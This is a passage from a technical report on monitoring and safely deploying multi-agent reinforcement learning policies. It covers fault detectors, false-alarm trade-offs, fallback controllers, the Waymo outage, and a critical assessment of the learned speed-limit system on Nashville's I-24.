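*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which one agent lands a spacecraft. Each detector learned from 30 normal runs and was then tested on 20 runs per fault, with the fault starting at step 166 of 500. For seven of the faults, the table lists the detector with the highest AUROC. The false-alarm column shows the share of normal steps that this detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay column uses the detector's own threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means that it never raised an alarm.

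| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Patterns over recent steps | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings jump to a new range | Density of normal states | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| All movements 2.2 times too large | Next-state predictor | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Engine stuck | Density of normal states | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movements gradually grow too large | Next-state predictor | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
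| Readings arrive late | Next-state predictor | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | Next-state predictor | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Sensor noise is easy to detect, but late readings are hard to detect because each one was normal a moment earlier. Even a one-step delay was enough to make the corridor shield fail. If every reading carries a time stamp, an operator can detect delays without a learned detector, using a few lines of code to compare the stamp with the clock.

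The next-state predictor had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was its largest error on a set of normal data, as in the model-car example. For the fault that made all movements too large, the detector of recent patterns had an AUROC of 0.899, slightly below the predictor's score on that fault, but raised the alarm after 27 steps. An operator who chose between them by AUROC alone would have received that alarm 270 steps later.

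Smaller changes are harder to detect. When movements were only 15% too large, the predictor's AUROC fell to 0.61. Changes this small can still matter. For the aircraft system ACAS Xu, a 4% lower speed made the difference between a proof of safety and a possible collision.

The benchmark also showed how a detector can be overrated. One method scored 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with steps before it. But the method's output rises late in every run, with or without a fault. When they instead compared steps after the fault with normal steps from the same point in the run, the method scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. All these figures come from one task and one policy, so the ranking of detectors may not hold elsewhere.

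Some failures are easier to recognise from the task than from the readings. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors for robots that handle objects. These monitors raise an alarm when a policy's behaviour becomes inconsistent or the task stops progressing, and they need no examples of failure. A progress monitor would suit the Overcooked agents that stood in a corner.

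### Teammates that act differently

In a team, a next-state predictor's errors don't show whether the environment or a teammate's behaviour has changed. If a car ends up closer to its neighbour than predicted, the road may be slippery or the neighbour may have driven differently. To detect changes in teammates, a separate detector has to predict their actions.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have each agent do this for the teammates whose actions it can observe or work out. A network with memory takes in the agent's own observations and predicts a teammate's next action as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For an action $a$ that is a single number, such as a steering angle, the score is

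$$z = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

An action exactly as predicted scores 0, and one that is three standard deviations off scores −4.5. If the predictions are right, $z$ averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, whatever the situation. This makes scores from a quiet road comparable with scores from a busy junction, where actions are harder to predict. The detector then keeps a running total of how far the scores fall below their average:

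$$c_t = \max\left(0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{-0.5 - z_t}{0.71} - w\right)$$

The allowance $w$ pulls the total back towards zero while the teammate acts normally. Suppose $w$ is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 5, and a teammate always steers 1.5 standard deviations away from the prediction. No single action is unusual, but each adds about 0.38 to the total, so the alarm goes off at the fourteenth step. A second total detects a teammate that follows the predictions too closely.

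In four simulated tasks with four to ten agents, this method detected the most harmful attacks with an AUROC above 0.95. The attacker controlled one agent's actions, for example to minimize the team's score. An uncompromised robot from another supplier would also look abnormal if it kept left where the others keep right. The detector can't distinguish sabotage from a different convention, but an operator would want an alarm in both cases.

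Another approach is to monitor the team as a whole. *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (2024) describes a network that compresses the observations of all agents and then reconstructs them. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the average training error by more than three standard deviations. After pre-training with up to three agents, the method easily flagged teams of four and five, and a team in which one agent received pure noise. These are mild tests, since an operator would already know the size of the team.

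The evidence on teams is limited, and most of it comes from small simulated teams in which researchers deliberately corrupted one agent. An operator would also need to know how often a monitor raises false alarms during weeks of ordinary work, and how well it detects a gradual change that affects every agent a little.

### 432 false alarms a day

Suppose a monitor checks each of 50 robots once a second, around the clock, and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.01% of checks. The number of false alarms per day is

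$$50 \times 86{,}400 \times 0.0001 = 432$$

or one every 200 seconds. If each alarm stops one robot for two minutes, the team loses 1.2% of its working time, which is probably tolerable. If each alarm stops the whole team for two minutes, the robots work for 200 seconds, stand still for 120, and lose nine hours a day. A real change once a month would be one alarm among about 13,000, and by then the staff would probably have stopped investigating them.

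To get down to one false alarm a day, the rate would have to be one in 4.32 million checks. Setting such a threshold by the ranking method takes about 4.32 million normal readings, a full day of data from all 50 robots. Requiring two alarms in a row from the same robot would need less data. If false alarms were independent, this would happen only about once in 23 days across the team, but the cause of a false alarm, such as sunlight on a camera, often lasts longer than a second, and then the second check adds little.

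A higher threshold also delays real alarms. In the steering example, a threshold of 5 is too low because a single action three standard deviations off exceeds it, and a normal teammate produces such an action about once every 370 steps. To exceed a threshold of 10, a single action has to be about four standard deviations off, which happens about once every 16,000 steps. But the alarm for the teammate that is always 1.5 standard deviations off then comes after 27 steps instead of 14. The model cars take 2.7 seconds to complete 27 steps and drive about two metres in that time. This kind of monitor is too slow to prevent a sudden collision, so the shield has to do that.

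In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) measured this trade-off for detectors that monitor only the team's reward. In their task, one agent knows the goal and sends messages, and the other has to move to it. After 20,000 episodes, they changed which goal earned the reward.

| What the detector tests | Episodes until alarm | False alarms before the change |
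|---|---|---|
| Reward, smoothed | 104 | 298 |
| Variation in the smoothed reward | 251 | 11 |
| Raw reward | 18,424 (missed in two of three runs) | 0 |

The numbers are rough because there were only three runs and the agents were still learning. A deployed team may also have no reward to monitor, since simulators often compute the reward from information that real sensors don't provide.

No threshold keeps missed changes, delays and needless stops all low. The operator can ease this trade-off by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Crossing a low threshold might make a robot slow down, which causes little disruption if the alarm is false, and crossing a higher one might make it stop.

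### Handing over in time

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, describes a design for aircraft, mainly drones, that is much like the Simplex architecture, with a monitor and a verified backup controller. It lets an operator use a "complex function", such as a neural network, that nobody has certified by the usual aviation methods. Four trusted parts surround this function: an input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a recovery function provides the fallback, and a switch determines which function controls the aircraft. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends verifying such an architecture with formal methods, since the network inside it may still behave unexpectedly.

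The standard distinguishes the limits that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor switches to the fallback. The threshold has to be far enough from the limits for the fallback to act in time. For example, a drone flying towards a boundary at 10 m/s needs 12.5 m to stop if its fallback can brake at 4 m/s². If the monitor takes up to 1.5 seconds to check and switch, the drone can travel another 15 m before braking, so the threshold has to be at least 27.5 m from the boundary.

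A new setting can make that figure wrong. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 3 m/s², the drone needs 31.7 m and crosses the boundary, even though the monitor and the switch both worked as designed. The operator therefore has to test both the policy and the fallback in the target setting. The standard counts a situation as covered only if the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it, so a detectable rotor failure is not covered if the only fallback needs all four rotors.

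The monitor may return control once the complex function behaves acceptably again, but this can happen too soon. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes a detector that averages its scores over time. In one example, the detector flagged a hostile robot at the start of a task, but the robot's later normal moves raised its average above the threshold, and it counted as normal again. An operator can prevent this by keeping a flagged robot on its fallback until a person clears it.

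### When one robot stops

The ASTM standard is written for a single monitored system, but it allows several such systems as long as they don't compete to issue the same commands. Fifty warehouse robots meet this condition because each robot's fallback controls only its own motors. But the robots share a floor, so one robot's fallback could still get in another robot's way.

A robot that stops in an aisle becomes an obstacle that the others may never have met in training. Their monitors may then raise alarms too. If each stopped robot causes $r$ others to stop on average, and $r$ is below 1, one false alarm stops

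$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

robots in total. With $r = 0.5$ this is two robots, and with $r = 0.9$ it is ten. If $r$ reaches 1, a single alarm can bring the whole team to a halt. The value of $r$ depends on the floor plan as well as the policy, so the operator has to measure it in the target setting, for instance by stopping robots at random and counting how many others follow.

The operator also has to check the fallback together with the policy. In a team of five, each robot may be running either the policy or the fallback, which gives 32 combinations, and training normally covers only the one where all five run the policy. Stopping isn't always safe, but it can be safer than moving away. In the task where two agents hold doors open by standing on plates, an agent that stops on its plate keeps the door open for the third. If its fallback sends it back to a charging point, the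 door closes and the third agent may be trapped.

Isolating a suspicious agent can cause similar trouble. *BARD-MARL* (2026) assigns suspicion scores to the agents that control traffic signals and can cut communication with those it flags. The neighbouring signals must then operate without messages they received in training. An operator who plans to isolate agents this way should include lost messages in training, or at least in testing.

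### When every robot stops at once

A shared cause can also trigger every robot's fallback at once. Suppose each of 50 robots asks a person for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. Two staff members can answer 120 requests an hour, far more than the 25 they receive on average. But if a lighting failure makes all 50 robots ask at once, the last one gets its answer after 25 minutes.

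Waymo's robotaxis are a large fleet with a common design and shared human support, though they are not a case of multi-agent reinforcement learning. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 affected nearly a third of the city and left many traffic lights dark. The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

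*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars froze mid-ride and that videos showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free certain cars before the rest could move. That is difficult if the support system treats each car as independent.

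Waymo introduced the practice of asking for confirmation when its service was new, and says it worked in smaller outages. A single car waiting for an answer is a minor nuisance, but the rule caused trouble when many cars followed it at once, which a test of one car would not have revealed. Waymo gave no figures for the number of requests or the waiting times, so its account doesn't show how much the cars contributed to the congestion, which Waymo attributed mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

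Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began an update that gives every car information about regional outages, so that the cars can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce the staff's workload, but presumably people will also confirm fewer of the cars' decisions.

A monitor for the whole fleet can detect a shared cause from the timing of the alarms. If each of 50 robots has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm per second, five independent false alarms would fall within the same ten-second interval less than once in a century. Five alarms that close together therefore almost certainly have a common cause, and the operator can make one decision for the fleet instead of responding to each robot separately. For example, the operator could clear the main aisles first and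 then stop the robots in groups.

After the power cut, Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman said regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal, 2025). An operator can rehearse such an event in simulation by triggering every robot's fallback at once and cutting off human help for an hour. It should then repeat the exercise, triggering the fallbacks in a random half of the robots, because a mix of stopped and moving robots may be harder to handle than a complete stop.

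## What happened when simulation-trained policies took over speed limits on a Nashville highway?

On March 8, 2024, a policy trained entirely in a traffic simulator began choosing the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24, between Nashville and Murfreesboro. About 160,000 vehicles use this highway on an average day. The policy had trained with eight signs and now controlled 67. A bad decision displays the wrong speed limit, and drivers choose how to respond. The agents can't collide with anything themselves, as robots or cars can.

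### Eight signs in a simulator

Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in a simulation of seven westbound miles of the highway, where traffic from a ramp causes a jam that builds for an hour and then clears. One training run took about 12.5 hours on a desktop computer. The policy sets each sign to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph based on nearby sensor readings and the limit just chosen downstream.

The reward for each sign has three terms:

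$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{adaptability}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{safety}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{mobility}}$$

The adaptability term is −10 if nearby traffic moves at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30, and otherwise 0. The safety term concerns sudden drops. If a sign's limit is more than 10 mph above the next one downstream, it loses 2 points for every 10 mph of difference, and it can gain points for keeping to the permitted step. The mobility term rises with the measured traffic speed $v$, from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 70 mph:

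$$r_{\text{mobility}} = \frac{e^{v/70}-1}{e-1}$$

Suppose traffic has slowed to 30 mph and the next sign downstream shows 30. A sign that also shows 30 scores about 0.16, all of it from mobility. A sign that shows 50 loses 2 points for adaptability and 1.2 for safety, which brings its score down to about −3.

The researchers assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, though each of those drivers also holds back the cars behind. They then tested the policy on 17 simulated miles with 34 signs, at compliance rates of 5%, 50% and 100%. In the 5% test, which had two bottlenecks, the policy cut a measure of speed differences along the road from 0.43 to 0.18. The rule-based algorithm running on the highway at the time reached 0.17.

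Both algorithms lengthened the queues. With 5% compliance, the longest queue under the learned policy was 29% longer than with no control. With full compliance, it was four times as long under the learned policy and more than seven times as long under the rule-based algorithm. The paper's headline 63.4% safety improvement is based on speed differences, not crashes. The simulation results were an early sign that smoother traffic would probably make drivers' trips somewhat longer.

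### Two months without touching the signs

The first published test on real data used sensor readings from January 8, 2024. The policy lowered the limits ahead of several waves of stop-and-go traffic and responded sensibly to the jam after a crash at about 9:10 a.m., although it had not been trained on crashes. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer shadow test, which ran on live data until the launch. The team studied the limits the policy would have posted and adjusted the surrounding rules until they were satisfied.

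Like any shadow test, this one did not show how drivers would react to the new policy's speed limits. The rule-based algorithm had been setting the real limits since June 2023, so the test covered traffic situations that arose under that algorithm, which may differ from those the new policy would produce.

In its 2024 paper, the team also measured the distance between observations in the simulator and those on the highway. A small distance means that the network's inputs on the highway resemble those from the simulator. It doesn't show that real drivers slow down like simulated ones when a limit drops, because it doesn't measure how one reading leads to the next. The policy could still work despite a large distance, since the best limit may be the same for many different readings.

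*Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) provides some evidence on how drivers respond by comparing posted limits with measured speeds from September 2023 to April 2024. The rule-based algorithm set the limits for most of that period. Compliance was almost perfect in the slow lane and lowest in the fast lane, and during peak hours it was worse for drivers heading into Nashville than for those heading out. These rates aren't comparable with the simulator's 5%, because a driver stuck behind a slow car also counts as compliant.

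### Four constraints

A national manual on road signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next where the signs are slowing traffic down. The reward encourages this but can't ensure it. In simulation, the policy broke the rule up to twice per three-hour run on average, which on the real highway would mean violations every day. The engineers therefore added a mask, a simple shield that removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses:

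$$A_{\text{invalid}} = \{a : a > a_{\text{downstream}} + 10\}$$

If the next sign downstream shows 40 mph, the mask removes 60 and 70, and the policy chooses among 30, 40 and 50. No sign shows less than 30, so the mask always leaves at least 30 and 40. Unlike some of the shields for robots, it never runs out of permitted actions. With the mask, the simulated signs never broke the rule, and traffic flowed about as well as before.

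The second constraint came from the traffic management centre, which wanted limits that motorists would find reasonable. When the policy chooses 30 mph, or 70 mph on a crowded road, a correction called speed matching replaces that limit with the measured traffic speed, rounded up to a multiple of 10. The new limit must still respect the 10 mph step. For example, if the policy picks 30 mph while traffic moves at 47 mph and the next sign shows 40 mph, drivers see 50 mph.

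The researchers call this correction a "safety guard", which is a little misleading because it can raise a limit. Suppose traffic at one sign is still moving at 60 mph, but there is a jam just ahead and the next sign shows 30. If the policy picks 30 to warn drivers early, the correction raises it to 40.

Some stretches have a legal maximum of 65 or 55 mph, and operators can set lower maximums for roadworks. The policy does not account for these maximums, because all signs share one network that was trained with a maximum of 70 mph. A third rule therefore reduces any limit above the local maximum to that maximum.

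The last constraint forbids a single sign from showing a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it. If drivers would pass 30, 60 and 50, the program has to lower the 60. The 2025 paper prints a formula that takes the maximum of the two neighbours:

$$V'' = \max(V'_{\text{downstream}}, V'_{\text{upstream}})$$

This gives 30, 50, 50. The 2024 paper prints the minimum instead, which gives 30, 30, 50. Both versions remove the isolated high limit, but their limits for the middle sign differ by 20 mph. The team has published the deployed code, so anyone rebuilding the system can check the formula there.

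The order of these steps also matters, because a later rule can undo what an earlier one ensured. The mask and speed matching come first, starting from the sign furthest downstream, and the legal maximum comes later. If traffic is flowing freely and operators cap one sign at 50 mph for roadworks, the next sign upstream will already be set to 70, because the capped sign was also set to 70 before the cap was applied. Drivers would then meet a drop of 20 mph, and none of the remaining steps would correct it. The traffic centre's software checks all limits again before posting them and may catch such cases. An operator who adds rules around a policy should test them in combination.

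### What the 98% counts

In the first six months, the signs made about 34 million decisions. The 2025 paper's abstract states that the policy was in control up to 98% of the time. The table shows how often the policy's choice reached drivers unchanged.

| Direction and time | All signs | Without signs that have a lower maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
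| Eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Leaving out the six signs in each direction with a lower maximum is defensible. Whenever traffic is light, the policy picks 70 there and the program changes it to 65 or 55, and these changes are weak evidence of the policy's quality. But the 98% is an average over the whole day, including nights when 70 is the obvious choice, so a policy that always showed 70 would probably score well too.

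During peak hours, when decisions matter most, the rules changed more than one in eight eastbound decisions, mostly through speed matching. The published training and simulated tests covered only the westbound side, which may partly explain this, although Zhang and colleagues don't test that explanation. The figures also exclude the mask's effect. If the policy would have preferred 70 but the mask allowed only 50 or less, the choice of 50 still counts as the policy's own.

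CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reported 70 million decisions and "98% effectiveness" in the system's first year. Sixty-seven signs updating every 30 seconds without interruption would make about that many decisions. If the 98% is the share of decisions that weren't overridden, "effectiveness" is the wrong word, because that share measures how often the policy agreed with a set of rules, not whether the speed limits helped anyone.

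### Better and earlier warnings

To check whether drivers received useful warnings, Zhang and colleagues used 276 cameras that track traffic on about four miles of the highway. They reasoned that a sign should have shown 30 mph if a car that passed it slowed to below 30 before the next sign. They counted a warning as false if the sign showed 30 but the car never slowed to 40 or less afterward. The data covered westbound traffic on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024.

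| Algorithm | Sensors it used | Data used to judge it | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned policy | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

In the camera data, the learned policy missed 11.4% of the slowdowns and the rule-based algorithm missed 25.6%. The "14% improvement" in the abstract is a difference of 14 percentage points, and the learned policy cut missed warnings by more than half. This is the best evidence in its favour, because both algorithms received the same readings on the same mornings. The comparison is still weakened by the fact that only the learned policy controlled the signs, so the rule-based algorithm had to respond to traffic that the learned policy had affected.

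An evaluation using only the roadside radar would have put the success rate at 98%. The radar averages speeds over time and across lanes, which hides short waves of slow traffic from both the policy and anyone evaluating it with the same data. About half of the missed warnings disappeared when the policy received camera data instead, so better sensors would help this policy without any retraining.

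The researchers also marked 546 unusual traffic jams by hand on maps of radar speeds from January to June 2024. On average, the learned policy responded in less than a minute and the rule-based algorithm in 2.15 minutes, a reported 75% reduction in delay. For part of this period, the learned policy had not yet launched and was still in its shadow test. The start times come from radar data, so the delay excludes the time a jam takes to reach the nearest sensor.

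On average, the traffic centre's own records of such events started more than nine minutes after the jam. Some of its staff now treat a sudden drop in the speed limits as a sign of a crash and point the nearest cameras at the spot.

### Did the learned policy prevent crashes?

The abstract also reports 26% fewer crashes and 50% fewer secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, often in the queue behind it. Both figures compare the year before and the year after June 20, 2023, when the first variable limits went live. The researchers counted a sign as active when it showed a speed limit below its maximum. For the year before, they ran the algorithm on old sensor data to work out when the signs would have been active.

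| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Sign inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The paper doesn't show how it calculated the 26%, which looks like the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. Adding these percentages isn't valid, but a valid comparison gives a similar result. If crashes near active signs had risen by 12% like the others, there would have been 20.7 a month, and the actual figure of 15.8 is 24% below that. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), a summary of Tennessee's final report, uses the 14% as its headline figure.

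The total number of crashes barely changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. Crashes fell when the signs were active and rose when they were inactive, as we would expect if the signs helped while the underlying risk was rising. But the same pattern would appear if the signs were active less often than in the reconstruction for the year before, because some crashes would then move from the active row to the inactive row. The 14% fall could also be due to chance, since it amounts to about 31 crashes in a year, with a margin of error of about 40. The fall in secondary crashes is too large to be chance alone.

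Even a real reduction couldn't be attributed to the learned policy alone. The policy controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of the "year after", following the rule-based algorithm. The project also added lane-closure signs, and drivers had time to get used to the system. Zhang and colleagues pooled data from the two algorithms to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects.

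Gu and Han used other highways around Nashville to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the new signs. They found 14.0% fewer rear-end crashes and 3.2% fewer sideswipes than expected. Adding up their estimates for all severity levels gives about 2,479 expected crashes against 2,330 recorded, a reduction of 6%. Their reported 18.1% fall in suspected serious injury crashes needs correcting, because their table lists 34 such crashes where the model expected about 29, which would be an increase. Their study doesn't separate the effects of the two algorithms.

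Their count of secondary crashes is also less favourable than the 50%. It shows 213 in the two years before the variable limits and 174 in the two years after, a fall of 18% (the text of the report gives 13.8%). The yearly figures are more awkward for the learned policy:

| July to June | Secondary crashes | Who set the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 116 | Fixed limits |
| 2022–23 | 97 | Fixed limits until late June |
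| 2023–24 | 78 | Rule-based until March, then learned |
| 2024–25 | 96 | Period after the learned policy's launch |

In the first full year after the policy took over, there were almost as many secondary crashes as in the last year of fixed limits. This makes it hard to credit the policy with halving these crashes. It doesn't show that the learned policy is worse than the rules, because traffic had grown and one year is a small sample.

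One remedy is to switch between the two algorithms weekly, in random order. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the fall from 18.4 to 15.8 crashes a month, an operator would need about 40 months of data under each algorithm. Missed warnings are much more common than crashes, so an operator could compare the algorithms on missed warnings within weeks, though the effect on crashes would remain uncertain for years.

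Queues grew longer in the simulation, and congestion also worsened on the highway. According to Gu and Han, peak congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier after the variable limits went live and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. Typical westbound delay rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes per mile. They suspect that the system's cautious settings and heavier traffic both contributed. According to the summary of Tennessee's own report, the change in travel times was negligible and the benefits were 4.98 times the costs, partly because the benefits included savings from reduced delay. Gu and Han calculated a ratio of 1.13 because they found no such savings and included the cost of the wider road project.

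### Sixteen releases and an uncertain present

The system kept changing after its launch. Engineers at Vanderbilt University first run each new version on live data for about a month without connecting it to the signs. They then connect it to the traffic centre's software and check its responses against a list of requirements. If it passes, the Tennessee Department of Transportation installs it, and the engineers run a copy at the university alongside it to spot problems quickly. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process.

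Some releases refined the speed-limit algorithm and others added data sources or functions, so the six-month results may not all come from the same version of the system. The process is still a good example for other operators because it repeats the shadow test after every change instead of relying on the one before the launch. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) also advises having reliable sensors and data in place before developing the model.

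Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the policy was still running. TDOT's undated project page, *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor*, describes a team that manages the highway and is working on the signals of a parallel road. The federal summary appeared in July 2026, but its data end in December 2024. It is therefore unclear whether the learned policy still sets the speed limits in late 2026.

NewsChannel 5's *TDOT confirms I-24 design shift as DriveTN eyes Choice Lanes outside Nashville* (2026) reports plans for two toll lanes in each direction on I-24, which should open in 2034 and 2035. Construction hasn't started. Roadworks, new merging points and a different number of lanes would put the policy in another new setting that the 2024 results wouldn't cover.

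### One hundred cars on the same road

Before the signs went live, researchers had tried to smooth traffic on this highway using cars driving in it. Their CIRCLES experiment ran from November 14 to 18, 2022, according to the timeline of I-24 MOTION, the camera network. *Resilient traffic systems* (Work, 2024) calls it the largest open-road test of cruise control designed to smooth stop-and-go waves. A computer in each car adjusted the cruise-control settings to the traffic conditions. With this kind of cruise control, a driver still has to steer and can brake at any time.

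*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang et al., 2024) describes a controller trained for this stretch of road. In the single-lane simulator, the lead car replays a speed recording from the real highway, the controlled car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the controlled car. The policy observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead, the gap between them, and suggested speeds for further down the road, which are based on traffic data about three minutes old. Its reward increases when the whole line of cars uses less fuel, and decreases for harsh acceleration and for gaps that are too small or too large.

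This policy was trained with a single agent, unlike the policy for the speed-limit signs. Lichtlé and colleagues introduced multiple agents only afterwards, when they put eight copies of the policy among 200 simulated vehicles. The copies don't communicate, and each reacts to the car directly ahead.

Two fixed rules limit what this policy can do. The car must accelerate if the gap to the car ahead exceeds 120 m or, at higher speeds, the distance it covers in six seconds. It must brake at 3 m/s² if it could reach the car ahead within six seconds. For safety, the second rule overstates the car's own speed, so it keeps the cars at least 30 m apart when both drive at 30 m/s.

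The gap the rule requires is enough for ordinary traffic but not for an emergency. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 56 m, while the controlled car, braking at 3 m/s², needs 150 m. The gap would have to be 94 m, about three times what the rule requires. Lichtlé and colleagues describe the rule's numbers as heuristic. A car that relied on the rule would still need a driver or a separate emergency brake.

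In simulation, the policy improved fuel economy by more than 15% on recordings with many stop-and-go waves while controlling only one car in every 25. The waves faded less when other cars could change lanes, because drivers moved into the gaps the controlled cars had opened.

Such savings are much harder to measure on a real highway, since nobody can rerun the same morning without the 100 cars. The cars would also have had to stay close together to match the simulated share of 4%. One hundred cars are 4% of 2,500 vehicles, and four lanes carry that many in about 20 minutes at 1,850 vehicles per lane per hour, the rate in the signs' training scenario. Spread over a four-hour rush at that rate, the 100 controlled cars would make up only about 0.3% of the traffic.

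## When should proof be required, and when are tests enough?

Engineering standards have long required stronger evidence where a failure could cause more harm. A neural network took over Nashville's speed limits without any proof about its behavior. Its developers relied on simulation, a shadow test and a few fixed rules. That may well be enough for signs, which can at worst show drivers a misleading number, but it would seem inadequate for a team of drones above a crowd.

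### What the standards demand

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. Engineers work out how much risk each safety function has to remove, then give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists the limits for each level. If the function works continuously or has to act at least once a year, the limit applies to dangerous failures per hour. If it has to act less often, the limit applies to the share of demands on which it fails. The table adds how much failure-free testing would establish each limit with 95% confidence, calculated with the 3/n rule.

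| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | under 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | under 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | under 1 in 1 million | 3 million | under 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | under 1 in 10 million | 30 million | under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | under 1 in 100 million | 300 million | under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

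Fifty robots working around the clock would need eight months to collect the hours for SIL 1 and almost 700 years for SIL 4, even if every robot's hours counted toward the total. The SIL therefore also sets how strictly engineers must design, document and check the function. One of the standard's lists, on avoiding design faults, includes formal methods as an option alongside simulation, inspections and checklists, and doesn't strictly require a proof even for SIL 4.

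According to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. Training data is a vague substitute for a written specification, and nobody can review a trained network as they would ordinary code. IEC (2026) lists a third edition as still in development, with voting closed on November 13. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I AI software, but covers class II only when the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 are also applied. In April 2026, ISO/IEC still listed a part of that specification as a committee draft.

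Aviation has stricter limits. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance for large passenger aircraft, allows a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people about once in 10 million flight hours. It allows a catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, at most about once in a billion hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted fewer than one accident from faulty aircraft systems in 10 million hours and assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could each cause one, so the billion-hour limit applies to each fault separately.

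The FAA adds that a single failure must not cause a catastrophe, and that a calculated probability is generally not enough by itself. By the same logic, a learned policy should never be the only protection against a fatal accident, however good its test record.

### The case for proof

By the 3/n rule, showing a rate of one in a billion takes about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{10^{-9}} = 3 \text{ billion hours}$$

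without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying without pause would need 342 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also rule out the shortcut of fixing each fault as it turns up and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from a real program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Developers who retrain a policy after every failure have the same problem, because each remaining fault is rarer than the one before. Retraining can also introduce new faults.

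Marzari and colleagues conclude that formal verification is essential for safety-critical policies because trials can't rule out rare failures. Results from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft, support this conclusion, since an exhaustive search found collisions that 300 million random simulations missed.

But there may be no one who can supply the proof. According to the same survey, most methods assume known or accurately approximated physics, and verifying whole teams is an open problem. In the earlier drone example, the proof covered decision trees that imitated the networks. If regulators required a proof for every safety-critical team, most operators would have to keep their current controllers, some of which are worse than the transferred policies.

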